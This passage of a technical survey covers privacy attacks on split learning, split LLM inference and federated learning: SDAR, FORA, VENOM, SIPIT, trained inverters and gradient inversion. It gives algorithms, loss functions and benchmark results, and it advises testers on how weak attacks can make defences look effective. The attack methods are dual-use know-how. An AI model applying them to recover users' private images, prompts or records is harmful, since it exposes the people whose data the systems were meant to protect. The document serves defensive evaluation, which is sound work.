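$$x' \leftarrow \arg\min_{x'} \lVert f_c(x'; \theta') - z \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

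$$\theta' \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta'} \lVert f_c(x'; \theta') - z \rVert^2$$

TV is the total variation. A wrong input and wrong weights can together produce the right activation. If the client's only layer multiplies a number by a weight and sends 6, the input could be 2 and the weight 3, or the other way round.

*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested UnSplit against ResNet-20, a smaller classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each batch took 70 to 116 minutes, and the reconstructions were unrecognizable at every cut tested, from 9 to 15 client layers. *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues, 2024) used UnSplit's published code and got good images only when the client ran a single layer. UnSplit is therefore worth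 running for very shallow cuts, but its failure at a deeper cut is very weak evidence that the activations are safe to send.

Zhu and colleagues' own attack is SDAR (Simulator Decoding with Adversarial Regularization), which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. The server follows the protocol and needs no weights or queries. It does need labelled auxiliary images from the same task, and every class in them must also occur in the client's data. While normal training goes on, the server also does the following for each batch:

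1. It trains a simulator $\tilde{f}$, its own stand-in for the client's layers. It passes auxiliary images through $\tilde{f}$ and then through its real layers $f_s$, and adjusts $\tilde{f}$ (but not $f_s$) so that the predictions match the labels.
2. It trains a decoder $D$ to turn the simulator's activations back into the auxiliary images.
3. It applies $D$ to the client's activations.

These steps alone are similar to PCAT, which also trains a stand-in for the client, and they work poorly at deep cuts. The simulator can learn an encoding that works with $f_s$ but differs from the client's. The decoder then reconstructs inputs very well from the simulator's activations but poorly from the client's.

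SDAR addresses this with two discriminators, networks that learn to tell real examples from imitations. The first, $d_1$, compares the simulator's activations with the client's, and the simulator pays a penalty when $d_1$ can tell them apart. The second, $d_2$, compares images decoded from private activations with real auxiliary images, and the decoder pays a penalty for pictures that look wrong. For an auxiliary image $x'$ with label $y'$, the two losses are

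$$\mathcal{L}_{\tilde{f}} = \ell\big(f_s(\tilde{f}(x')), y'\big) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_1(\tilde{f}(x')), 1\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{D} = \lVert D(\tilde{f}(x')) - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(d_2(D(z)), 1\big)$$

where BCE (binary cross-entropy) is small when the discriminator's output is near 1, its verdict for "real". Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.00001$. The decoder and discriminators also receive the labels, which the server has in plain split learning.

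The table gives the mean squared error per pixel for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Client's layers (of 20) | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0667 |
| 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0673 |
| 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0679 |
| 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |

As a baseline, a plain grey rectangle would have a mean squared error of about 0.064, because CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. UnSplit did slightly worse than the rectangle at every depth. At the deepest cut, PCAT did only slightly better than the rectangle, while SDAR's error was about a third of the rectangle's.

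Most of SDAR's advantage comes from $d_1$. Removing it raised the error at 15 layers from 0.0212 to 0.0579, while removing $d_2$ raised it only to 0.0234. The attack still worked under less favourable conditions. The error was 0.0297 with an auxiliary set one twentieth the size of the client's dataset, and 0.0258 when the server didn't know the client's architecture. Removing ten of CIFAR-100's 100 classes from the auxiliary data raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329.

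The design of the client's network also affected how much leaked. PlainNet-20, which is ResNet-20 without the shortcuts that carry information past some layers, gave errors from 0.0144 to 0.0350 at the same cuts. Networks with more filters per layer leaked more because they send more numbers for each image. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier attacks were often tested on unusually wide networks with shallow cuts, which made the attacks look stronger than they were.

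In a U-shaped split, the server lacks the labels and the last layers. SDAR therefore trains a second simulator for those layers, and randomly changes some of the auxiliary labels so that the simulator doesn't memorize them. On CIFAR-10 it recovered about 98% of the private labels at every cut, and the image error stayed below 0.025 at the deepest cut. Keeping the labels on the device did not protect them from a server with enough labelled examples of its own.

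In these experiments, the server's and client's images came from two parts of the same dataset. A real server would rarely have such closely matched images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, proposes FORA, an attack that can use less closely matched images. It also trains a substitute client, but it ignores the labels and the server's layers and only tries to make the substitute's activations statistically similar to the real ones. To do this, it uses a discriminator and the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of activations. When training ends, the server trains a decoder on the substitute and applies it to the private activations it saved from the end of training.

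Xu and colleagues used FORA to attack a MobileNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 auxiliary images from another collection, CINIC-10. At four successively deeper cuts, FORA's SSIM was 0.93, 0.83, 0.62 and 0.03, so the attack went from nearly perfect to useless. PCAT scored 0.85, 0.64, 0.29 and 0.12, even though they gave it 5% of the private images. FORA scored only 0.49, 0.48, 0.19 and 0.19 against a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with auxiliary faces from a different collection.

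### When the client's layers don't stay secret

SDAR and FORA both build a copy of the client's layers in order to reconstruct the images. In *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (CVPR 2026), the copy is the attacker's goal. The paper deals with vertical federated learning, where the client's layers are called the bottom model and their outputs are called embeddings. Earlier attackers queried the system and trained a model to reproduce the embeddings it returned. Clients responded by adding noise to the embeddings or splitting their computation into several branches.

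The paper's attack, VENOM, exploits the relations between embeddings, which these defences leave largely intact. Customers with similar records tend to have embeddings that stay close together even after the client adds noise. VENOM learns which embeddings are close, links each one to its neighbours, and trains a copy that reproduces both the embeddings and the neighbourhoods. On six datasets, it beat the standard stealing methods with and without defences, and it still worked when the auxiliary data came from a different distribution.

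This weakens any argument that a system is safe because the server doesn't have the client's weights. A server with a good copy can run the weight-based search on it, or use it to make all the image–activation pairs that a decoder needs. How much the server gains depends on how good the copy is. In Xu and colleagues' experiments at the second cut on CIFAR-10, the activations from FORA's substitute had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the client's (1 means identical direction), against 0.59 for PCAT's, and FORA's reconstructed images were also better. Testing should therefore include an attack with a stolen copy even when the threat model assumes the server doesn't know the weights.

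### How much does a real server know?

Wang, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models*, doubted that the published attacks suit a server that helps people fine-tune a large model. Such a server can't predict whether a customer will bring photographs of a dog or of themselves, so it has no good auxiliary data. Training is also short, taking 400 to 2,000 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiments compared with 20,000 in Zhu and colleagues'. Both facts make attacks that learn during training less likely to work, and Wang and colleagues name PCAT as one that may fail. SDAR and FORA also need auxiliary data and many training steps, though they didn't test either attack.

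But the server usually has the pretrained model, and this mattered more. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on small sets of photographs of a toy duck, a dog and two well-known businessmen. At around step 400, they ran the weight-based search with the original, public weights. It reconstructed the images about as well as a search with the client's current weights, and better than UnSplit did. A longer text prompt made the reconstruction somewhat worse, because the attacker also had to guess the prompt.

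Moving the cut deeper into Stable Diffusion made the reconstructions clearer, even though the client then held 36% of the trained parameters instead of 6%. The model's main network has shortcuts that carry the output of each early block directly to a late one, so a client that keeps more early blocks sends the server the outputs of all of them.

The trained decoder did much worse. With a public set of face photographs as auxiliary data, it produced faces whose identity was hard to recognize, and its reconstructions of ducks and dogs were even worse. The doubts about auxiliary data were justified for this decoder, but they don't apply to attacks that only need weights. They don't rule out FIA-Flow either, since a server with the pretrained weights can make its own pairs. The argument also doesn't cover a hospital that trains a network from scratch with a server over many thousands of steps,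 on a task they both know.

Semenov and colleagues take a different line. They argue that some client architectures resist reconstruction, starting from a client with one dense layer, in which every output depends on every input. Let $X$ be the data, with one record per row, and $W$ the weights, so the client sends $H = XW$. Now take any orthogonal matrix $U$, meaning one with $UU^\top = I$. A second client with data $XU$ and initial weights $U^\top W$ would send

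$$XU\,U^\top W = XW,$$

which is exactly the same message. The two clients also stay in step during training. With step size $\eta$ and returned gradient $G$, the second client's new weights are

$$U^\top W - \eta\,(XU)^\top G = U^\top\big(W - \eta X^\top G\big),$$

which again equals $U^\top$ times the first client's. A server that knows nothing about the data can't tell which of the two it is dealing with, however long it watches.

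The proof is correct, but its condition is hard to meet. Multiplying an image by $U$ mixes all its pixels, and the result usually looks like static, so a server that knows the records are X-rays can rule out nearly every alternative. The theorem doesn't cover SDAR and FORA, which use example images this way, or attackers who can make queries. If the layer has 784 inputs and at least as many outputs, 784 linearly independent input-output pairs are normally enough to solve for $W$ and invert it. Semenov and colleagues add that knowing the weights wouldn't help the server, but this holds only if the client has secretly applied some $U$ to its data first.

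In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, UnSplit recovered the digits from a one-layer convolutional client but not from a dense one. It matched the dense client's activations with an error of only 0.00000003 but still produced the wrong images, as expected from the theorem. The dense network was nearly as accurate as the convolutional one (98.4% against 98.7%). On CIFAR-10, using dense layers reduced accuracy more, from 93.6% to 89.3%. An attack that manipulates the returned gradients also failed on dense clients, even though its server had example images. The theorem doesn't explain that failure, and a better-trained attack might succeed.

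Semenov and colleagues did not test SDAR or FORA, and FIA-Flow came later. Ren and colleagues' results on Swin-B and DINOv2-B suggest that dense layers alone won't stop an attacker who can query the model, because transformers apply dense layers to each image patch. None of the dense-layer experiments used tabular data, so they don't establish that dense layers protect tabular models, which often begin with them. Anyone attacking a bank's model also already knows roughly how ages and incomes are distributed, which could help them reconstruct the inputs.

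### How a test can mislead

A weak attack makes a leaky system look safe. At the 15-layer cut, PCAT's error was close to that of guessing a grey rectangle, but SDAR later recovered recognizable images from the same kind of activations. The tester can guard against this by training a decoder on the client's real layers, which the attacker doesn't have. If that decoder works and the attacker's doesn't, the activations contain the information, and only the attacker's lack of a good copy of those layers protects it.

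Auxiliary data that are too close to the private data have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues' decoder did very well when they trained it on the same photographs that it later had to reconstruct, but a real attacker who already had those photographs would not need to reconstruct them. A close match helps even without shared images. FORA's SSIM on CelebA at the second cut was 0.48 with faces from another collection and 0.78 with faces from CelebA's own test set. Xu and colleagues removed the images shared with CIFAR-10 from CINIC-10. A hospital should divide its X-rays by patient rather than by image, because two X-rays of the same patient can show the same ribs and pacemaker.

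Generative attacks such as FIA-Flow can also produce convincing detail that was never in the message. At ResNet-50's last stage, FIA-Flow's second stage tripled the share of images with the right main object, from 6% to 18%, while the PSNR stayed about the same. Taking five steps instead of one raised the share to 37% but lowered the PSNR by 0.7 dB, so the images became more recognizable but less accurate. The activation at that depth carries the type of object, since the network is about to classify it, but the server could learn this more easily by finishing the classification. The generator may have added finer details, such as the markings on a particular dog.

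Perera and colleagues' method reveals some of this invention because it can generate several different images from one activation. Details that differ between these images can't have come from the activation, but those that stay the same may still come from the generator, which would draw ribs on any chest X-ray. The tester can check this by giving the decoder another patient's activation and comparing the result with the first patient's X-ray. If the similarity score is hardly lower than it was with the first patient's own activation, the resemblance came from the generator.

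## Test the hidden states and embeddings of language models

A split language model sends the server one hidden state for every token of the user's text. The image attacks gradually improved a rough guess, so their results varied in how close they came to the original. Text is an easier target because every token comes from a fixed list, which has 50,257 entries for GPT-2 and about 128,000 for Llama-3. An attacker with the client's layers can compute the hidden state a candidate token would produce and identify the exact token if the result matches what the client sent.

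An attacker whose estimate of a token's embedding is slightly off can also usually correct it by rounding to the nearest real embedding. A language model begins by looking up each token's embedding in a table. In the smallest GPT-2, this table holds 50,257 embeddings of 768 numbers each, which leaves almost all of the 768-dimensional space empty. *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names this sparsity as one of two reasons why prompts are so exposed.

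In models of this kind, the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can find the tokens one at a time, from left to right. For a passage of 20 GPT-2 tokens, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. Trying whole passages would be hopeless, since there are about $10^{94}$ possible passages of that length.

### Why different prompts have different hidden states

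Testing candidates would fail if two different texts produced the same hidden state. This seems possible, because several steps inside a language model discard information when taken alone. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost never happens. Write $r(s; \theta)$ for the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. Let $\theta_T$ be the weights after $T$ steps of training. Then, with probability one over the random choice of initial weights,

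$$s \neq s' \implies r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T).$$

The theorem applies to decoder-only models, which process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU satisfy this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a corner at zero.

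For the proof, take two different prompts and define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. Since $h$ is real-analytic, it's either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One example of weights that separate the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, choose weights that pass that token's embedding straight through to the end. If they differ earlier, set an attention head to copy information from the first difference to the last position. Collisions therefore have no volume, and a random draw from a continuous distribution lands on one with probability zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the same holds for all pairs at once.

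The first argument about collisions also applies after training, because the weights still have a continuous distribution after every gradient step. Each step is a real-analytic function of the weights, and outside a set of zero volume, it can stretch or bend a region of weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume.

You can build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping them changes nothing. As stated, the theorem also doesn't cover Adam, the variant of gradient descent that most language model developers use.

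A bigger limitation for privacy is that the theorem doesn't give a minimum distance between hidden states. Two could differ only in the twentieth decimal place, and a computer would store them as the same numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, compared the last hidden states of all roughly 5 billion pairs in several models, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Hidden-state vectors usually also get longer with depth, so the growing distance doesn't prove that deeper states are easier to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues then added every possible next token to each of the ten closest prompts, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

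Even so, an attacker may not be able to recover the input from a unique hidden state. A well-encrypted message also determines its text uniquely for a given key, but someone without the key can't read it.

### Recovering the prompt with SIPIT

SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the text by testing candidate tokens at each position, from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, the prompt is *ab*, and each hidden state is a single number. The attacker receives the hidden states 0.2 and 1.1.

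1. The attacker runs *a*, *b* and *c* through the client's layers and gets 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5. The first token must be *a*.
2. The attacker runs *aa*, *ab* and *ac* and gets, at the second position, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.3. The second token must be *b*.

For $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, SIPIT takes at most $T|V|$ trials. It usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to order the candidates.

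Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 made of random tokens. SIPIT recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. They then tried 50 ten-token prompts on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with weights rounded to four bits (FP4). SIPIT again recovered everything, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

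The method also tolerates some error in the hidden states. In the example, the closest candidates at the second position are 0.2 apart, so an error below 0.1 can't make the wrong one look nearer. In general, let $\pi$ be the text before position $t$ and $h_t(\pi v)$ the hidden state after adding token $v$. The smallest gap between candidates is

$$\Delta_{\pi,t} = \min_{v \neq v'} \lVert h_t(\pi v) - h_t(\pi v') \rVert,$$

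and SIPIT is guaranteed to succeed if the error at each position is shorter than $\Delta_{\pi,t}/2$.

A client can't assume that noise above the bound is safe. An attacker who picks the nearest candidate chooses wrongly only if the noise moves the state more than halfway towards another candidate. Independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on 768 numbers has a total length of about $28\sigma$, but it moves the state by only about $\sigma$ in the direction of any given candidate. The noise could therefore be several times longer than the bound and still leave the token recoverable.

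SIPIT needs the weights and the hidden states at every position, in order. A client in split inference normally sends all of these states, although some defences permute them first. The theorem guarantees that the last hidden state alone contains enough information to recover the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to do so efficiently.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, compared SIPIT with their own method, which adjusts an embedding freely and chooses a token only at the end. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, their method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 search steps and up to 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attributed the improvement to the extra candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with up to 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%. SIPIT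 recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

Most of the errors fell on very common words and word pieces, such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were recovered almost perfectly. Since a reader can often fill in a missing "of", the share of exact recoveries understates what leaks. The attacker can also check the result without seeing the original, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting hidden states with the observed ones. By the end of the prompt, the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for exact ones.

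### Long prompts and attackers without the weights

At the Llama test's rate of about 55 seconds per token, SIPIT would take two and a half days to recover a 4,000-token prompt. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) search for all the tokens at once instead of one at a time. Their attackers are a curious server and a safety auditor who reads a model's hidden states to detect false or harmful output.

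For shallow cuts, the first attack adjusts a set of embeddings until their hidden states match the received ones, then replaces each embedding with the nearest token. At deeper cuts, the gradients become enormous and the search fails. The second attack, Token Basis Selection, builds each embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors and adjusts only the weight on each vector, which keeps the gradients manageable. For Llama-3-8B, it has to find about 4,000 numbers per token, while an attack that gives every vocabulary entry its own weight has to find more than 120,000.

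The table shows results for 479 short prompts on a 32-layer Llama-2. Token F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the attack recovered.

| Layer | Attack | Token F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct embedding search | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69.1 | 31.7% |
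| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 56.0 | 4.0% |

This decline probably reflects the difficulty of the search more than a loss of information, so it is weak evidence that a deeper cut protects text as it did photographs. SIPIT's running time on GPT-2 rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, and Dong and colleagues did much better with other settings. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token F1 of 86.88. On the 25 longest prompts from a collection of mental-health questions, their best settings averaged 97.88. They recovered none of the long prompts in these Llama-3 tests perfectly, but some errors were close substitutes, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

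Dong and colleagues also consider an attacker who lacks the weights but can run their own texts through the model and see the hidden states. This attacker can train an inverter, a second language model that turns hidden states into text. The researchers trained one on about 9,500 general-purpose prompts, and it reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. It failed on programming problems, which looked too different from its training data. Against a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the inverter scored 90.8 on mental-health questions and 60.4 on programming. Unlike the search, it writes fluent text, but it sometimes leaves out whole sentences.

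They then tried four defences against the inverter, all at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They measured how much each defence reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Defence | Effect on the model | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Storing weights in 4 or 8 bits | Slight at 4 bits | Almost none |
| Setting random parts of the hidden states to zero | Close to guessing when 70% or more are zero | Similarity to the original still above 70 out of 100 |
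| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | Below 40% at $\sigma = 0.01$; guessing at 0.05 | Almost none at 0.01; stops the attack at 0.05 |
| Laplace noise on the hidden states | Mild loss at a privacy parameter of $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ | Almost none at that setting |

None of the four stopped the inverter while leaving the model useful. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reconstruction can score well on similarity of meaning even when many of its tokens are wrong. In another of their tests, reconstructed programming problems scored 77 for similarity but had a token F1 of only 28. The Laplace noise was also far too weak to give a meaningful differential privacy guarantee, since a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and useful values are usually in single figures. Still, Token Basis Selection recovered nothing meaningful even under the weakest Laplace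 noise they tried, so testing a noise defence with that attack alone would have made the defence look effective.

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) uses a simpler attack. It studies systems such as Petals, in which volunteers each run a few layers of a large model. A volunteer can send queries as a client and see the resulting hidden states as a server, without knowing the layers in between. Luo and colleagues found that changing "dog" to "cat" in a sentence changes the hidden state at that position far more than the hidden states at later positions. Hidden states for the same token therefore form clusters, and an ordinary classifier can learn to predict the token from its hidden state. A mistake on one token doesn't affect the next, and the length of the prompt doesn't matter.

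With unlimited queries, the classifier correctly identified more than 90% of tokens, even when its training texts came from a different source than the victim's. An attacker with few queries and no example texts typically identified more than 50%, far more than by always guessing the most common token. Luo and colleagues found that early layers leaked more than late ones. A query limit doesn't restrict a server that holds the public weights.

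### Does fine-tuning protect the text?

Yao and Li came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* Their server follows the protocol and knows the pretrained weights, but not the client's weights once fine-tuning has begun. It attacks by adapting UnSplit, an attack on images, to start from the pretrained weights instead of random ones, search for embeddings, and round each to the nearest token.

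The client ran the embedding layers and one transformer layer on Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of tokens the attack recovered at the first two training steps.

| Model | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.57% | 0.42% |
| OPT | 43.55% | 2.95% |
| Llama 2 | 36.08% | 0.88% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 29.13% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 | 19.82% | 0.12% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.72% | 1.17% |

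Yao and Li concluded that split learning can keep data private during fine-tuning, and that a client can prevent the remaining leakage by using public text for the first step.

But their study covers only this kind of attack. They exclude query attacks because a server that sends doctored inputs or gradients would harm the training, and the client would notice. That doesn't apply to a server that runs its own texts through its own copy of the pretrained layers. They also exclude trained inverters, arguing that the server has no text like the client's and that privacy would already be lost if it did. That last argument is unconvincing, because having other people's medical questions doesn't reveal this patient's. Dong and colleagues' inverter learned from general prompts and still recovered most of the mental-health questions.

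The attack also looks weak because it recovers only a fifth of the tokens from Llama 3 at the first step, when the server has exactly the right weights. SIPIT recovered every token from Llama-3.1, although from much shorter prompts.

Yao and Li's experiments point to dropout, rather than the change in the client's weights, as the cause of the sudden drop at the second step. They used a learning rate of 0.000005 when fine-tuning the whole model, so a single step changes each weight by only a few millionths. Dropout sets a random selection of values to zero during training and scales up the rest, so the same text produces a different hidden state each time. With dropout turned off, accuracy at the second step rose to over 80% for GPT-2 and over 50% for OPT, which shows that one step of changed weights had given the client almost no protection.

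Dropout can't be the whole explanation either. At the first step, the attack worked on GPT-2 even with dropout on, and turning it off made little difference. This may be because the client and the server's copy started with the same random seed and zeroed the same values, but this is a guess. Llama models use no dropout by default, yet the attack failed on them at the second step too. Yao and Li's other explanation, that layer normalisation stores averages from the client's data, is wrong. Layer normalisation recomputes its averages from each token's own vector, whereas batch normalisation does store averages from the data.

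The attack's success depended heavily on passage length. The main experiments used 1,024-token passages. When Yao and Li repeated the second-step attack on GPT-2 with 128-token passages, it recovered over 80% of them, and accuracy fell below 1% only when they doubled the length to 256. This result seems to conflict with their claim that the attack fails after the first step. Many chat messages and clinical notes are shorter than 128 tokens.

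Longer fine-tuning makes some attacks harder. Dong and colleagues used Llama-3 to attack a medical model that had been fine-tuned from it. Even after they adjusted their copy to imitate the medical model, the search reached an F1 of only 43 on the mental-health questions, compared with more than 90 with the exact weights. Their trained inverter worked better when the weights differed, scoring 79 on Llama-3 after being trained on Llama-3.1's hidden states. If fine-tuning is light, the server may not need an inverter, since Politis and Pappas recovered nearly as many tokens from GPT-2 with the public weights as with the client's own.

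A tester should therefore attack the client at the start, middle and end of fine-tuning, using short and long passages and at least one trained inverter. The tester should also set dropout as it will be in real use. Dropout is normally off during split inference, so it offers no protection there.

### Attributes, sentence embeddings and stored states

An attacker may care about a single fact in the text. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) infers such facts without first rebuilding the prompt or training on labelled examples. Its attack represents each possible value of an attribute as hidden states and looks for the closest match in the states it received. Hidden states in a given layer tend to point in similar directions, which makes all the candidates look alike, so the attack corrects for this layer by layer. Because a word may be split into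 several tokens, the attack compares short windows of states instead of single ones. In the best results for three real-world datasets, the top-ranked candidate was correct 99.7%, 98.0% and 98.6% of the time. How strong these results are depends on how many candidates there were and how common the right answer was.

Some systems send or store only one vector for a whole passage. Search services, for example, use these sentence embeddings to find documents with similar meanings. SIPIT needs a vector for each position, so it can't recover text from a sentence embedding, but trained models can. Słowikowski and Majewski describe Vec2Text, which guesses a text, embeds it, compares the result with the stolen vector and revises the guess repeatedly. GEIA generates the text directly from the vector. Neither guarantees an exact result, but a client that averages its hidden states shouldn't assume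 that the text can't be recovered. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, extend the concern to the model's answers, which can also leak.

Attackers can also target the vectors that a language model caches for earlier tokens. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. In PromptPeek, an ordinary user of a shared service sends guesses and watches the order in which the service answers. The order shows whether a guess reused part of another user's cache and therefore matched that user's prompt. In the other attack, the attacker is the provider, who can read the cache directly. Each entry corresponds to one token, and the entries from a single layer are enough to recover the prompt.

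Some recent models replace part of this cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that every new token updates. Each number mixes information from many tokens, so no entry can be matched to a particular word. Fu and colleagues tested whether the state still contains private facts. They invented 128 people, gave each a private condition from a list of four, and included that condition in a conversation with Granite-4.0-H-350M, a small model with a recurrent state. They trained a classifier on 96 people and tested it on the other 32, whose conversations used different wording.

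The classifier received 8,192 randomly chosen numbers out of 5.5 million, or 0.149% of the state, each reduced to an integer from 0 to 8. It identified the condition 68.8% of the time in one run and 82.8% in another, compared with 25% by guessing. Each run had only 64 test records, two per person, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both are far above chance. With 32 numbers chosen for their usefulness on the training data, the classifier was right 75% of the time in both runs.

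The states also retain private information after the conversation changes topic. In a similar test on Qwen3.5-2B, Fu and colleagues continued each conversation for 24 turns about public matters. A classifier trained on the states from before those turns still identified the private condition 42.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% on matched conversations in which they had replaced the condition. On comments by 300 synthetic authors, ages predicted from the Qwen state were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median.

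Deleting a fact from the visible conversation therefore doesn't remove it from a recurrent state that the service keeps using. For such a model, the message inventory needs an entry for the state that records how long the server stores it and who can read it.

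## Test the gradients and weight updates sent in federated learning

In federated learning, the activations stay on the client, and the server receives a gradient or a change in the weights. This update looks much less like the data than an activation does, because it has the shape of the model and combines a whole batch. But the server always has the complete model with its current weights, which a server in split learning may lack, so it can calculate the update that any guessed input would produce. Attackers use this in two ways. Gradient matching searches for data that would produce the received update, and exact recovery solves for the data algebraically. The two methods work on different kinds of model, so a tester needs both.

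### Gradient matching

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, describe the basic attack as a search for the input whose gradient is closest to the gradient $g$ that the client sent. With a known label $y$ and a penalty $R$ for implausible images, the objective is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d\big(\nabla_w \ell(x', y),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x')$$

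where $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. This is the search that attackers run on activations, with gradients in their place. For a batch, the attacker adjusts all the guessed images at once. The gradient of the last layer usually gives away the labels beforehand, at least when no two images in the batch share a class.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They tested it on small networks, measured the squared distance between the two gradients, and used no image penalty. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared only the gradients' directions, added a total variation penalty, and reconstructed larger images from ResNets. GradInversion (2021) also penalized guesses that didn't fit the averages stored in the model's normalization layers. Other attackers searched through the outputs of an image generator, so that every guess was a realistic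 picture. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues observe that the core objective has hardly changed since 2019, and attribute most of the progress to easier test conditions and extra information for the attacker.

A strong image prior can make an attack seem to recover more from a gradient than it does. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, ran GGL, an attack that searches through a generator's outputs, with random noise in place of the client's gradient. GGL still produced pictures of the right kind of object because it had the labels. A tester should therefore compare any generator-based reconstruction with what the generator produces from the label alone.

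Guo and colleagues also found that matching is harder with larger batches, larger images, deeper networks and better-trained models. The attack did worse on a single image with ResNet-50 than on 64 images with the smaller ResNet-18. Repeated labels also make matching harder, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. For batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the PSNR fell from 22.0 dB when all the labels differed to 14.0 dB when all four were the same.

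### Exact recovery from a fully connected layer

Some models let the attacker skip the search. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, as it often is in models of tabular data. Neuron $j$ computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ and passes on $\max(0, z_j)$. Write $c_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$ for its sensitivity, the rate at which the loss changes with $z_j$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = c_j\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j.$$

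If the neuron fires and $c_j$ isn't zero, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns $x$ exactly. For a batch, both gradients are sums over the examples that activate the neuron:

$$G_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad h_j = \sum_i c_{ij}.$$

The division still works when only one example activates the neuron. When several do, the ratio is a weighted sum of their inputs, with weights that add up to 1. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this constraint to guide gradient matching, so an attacker can combine the two methods.

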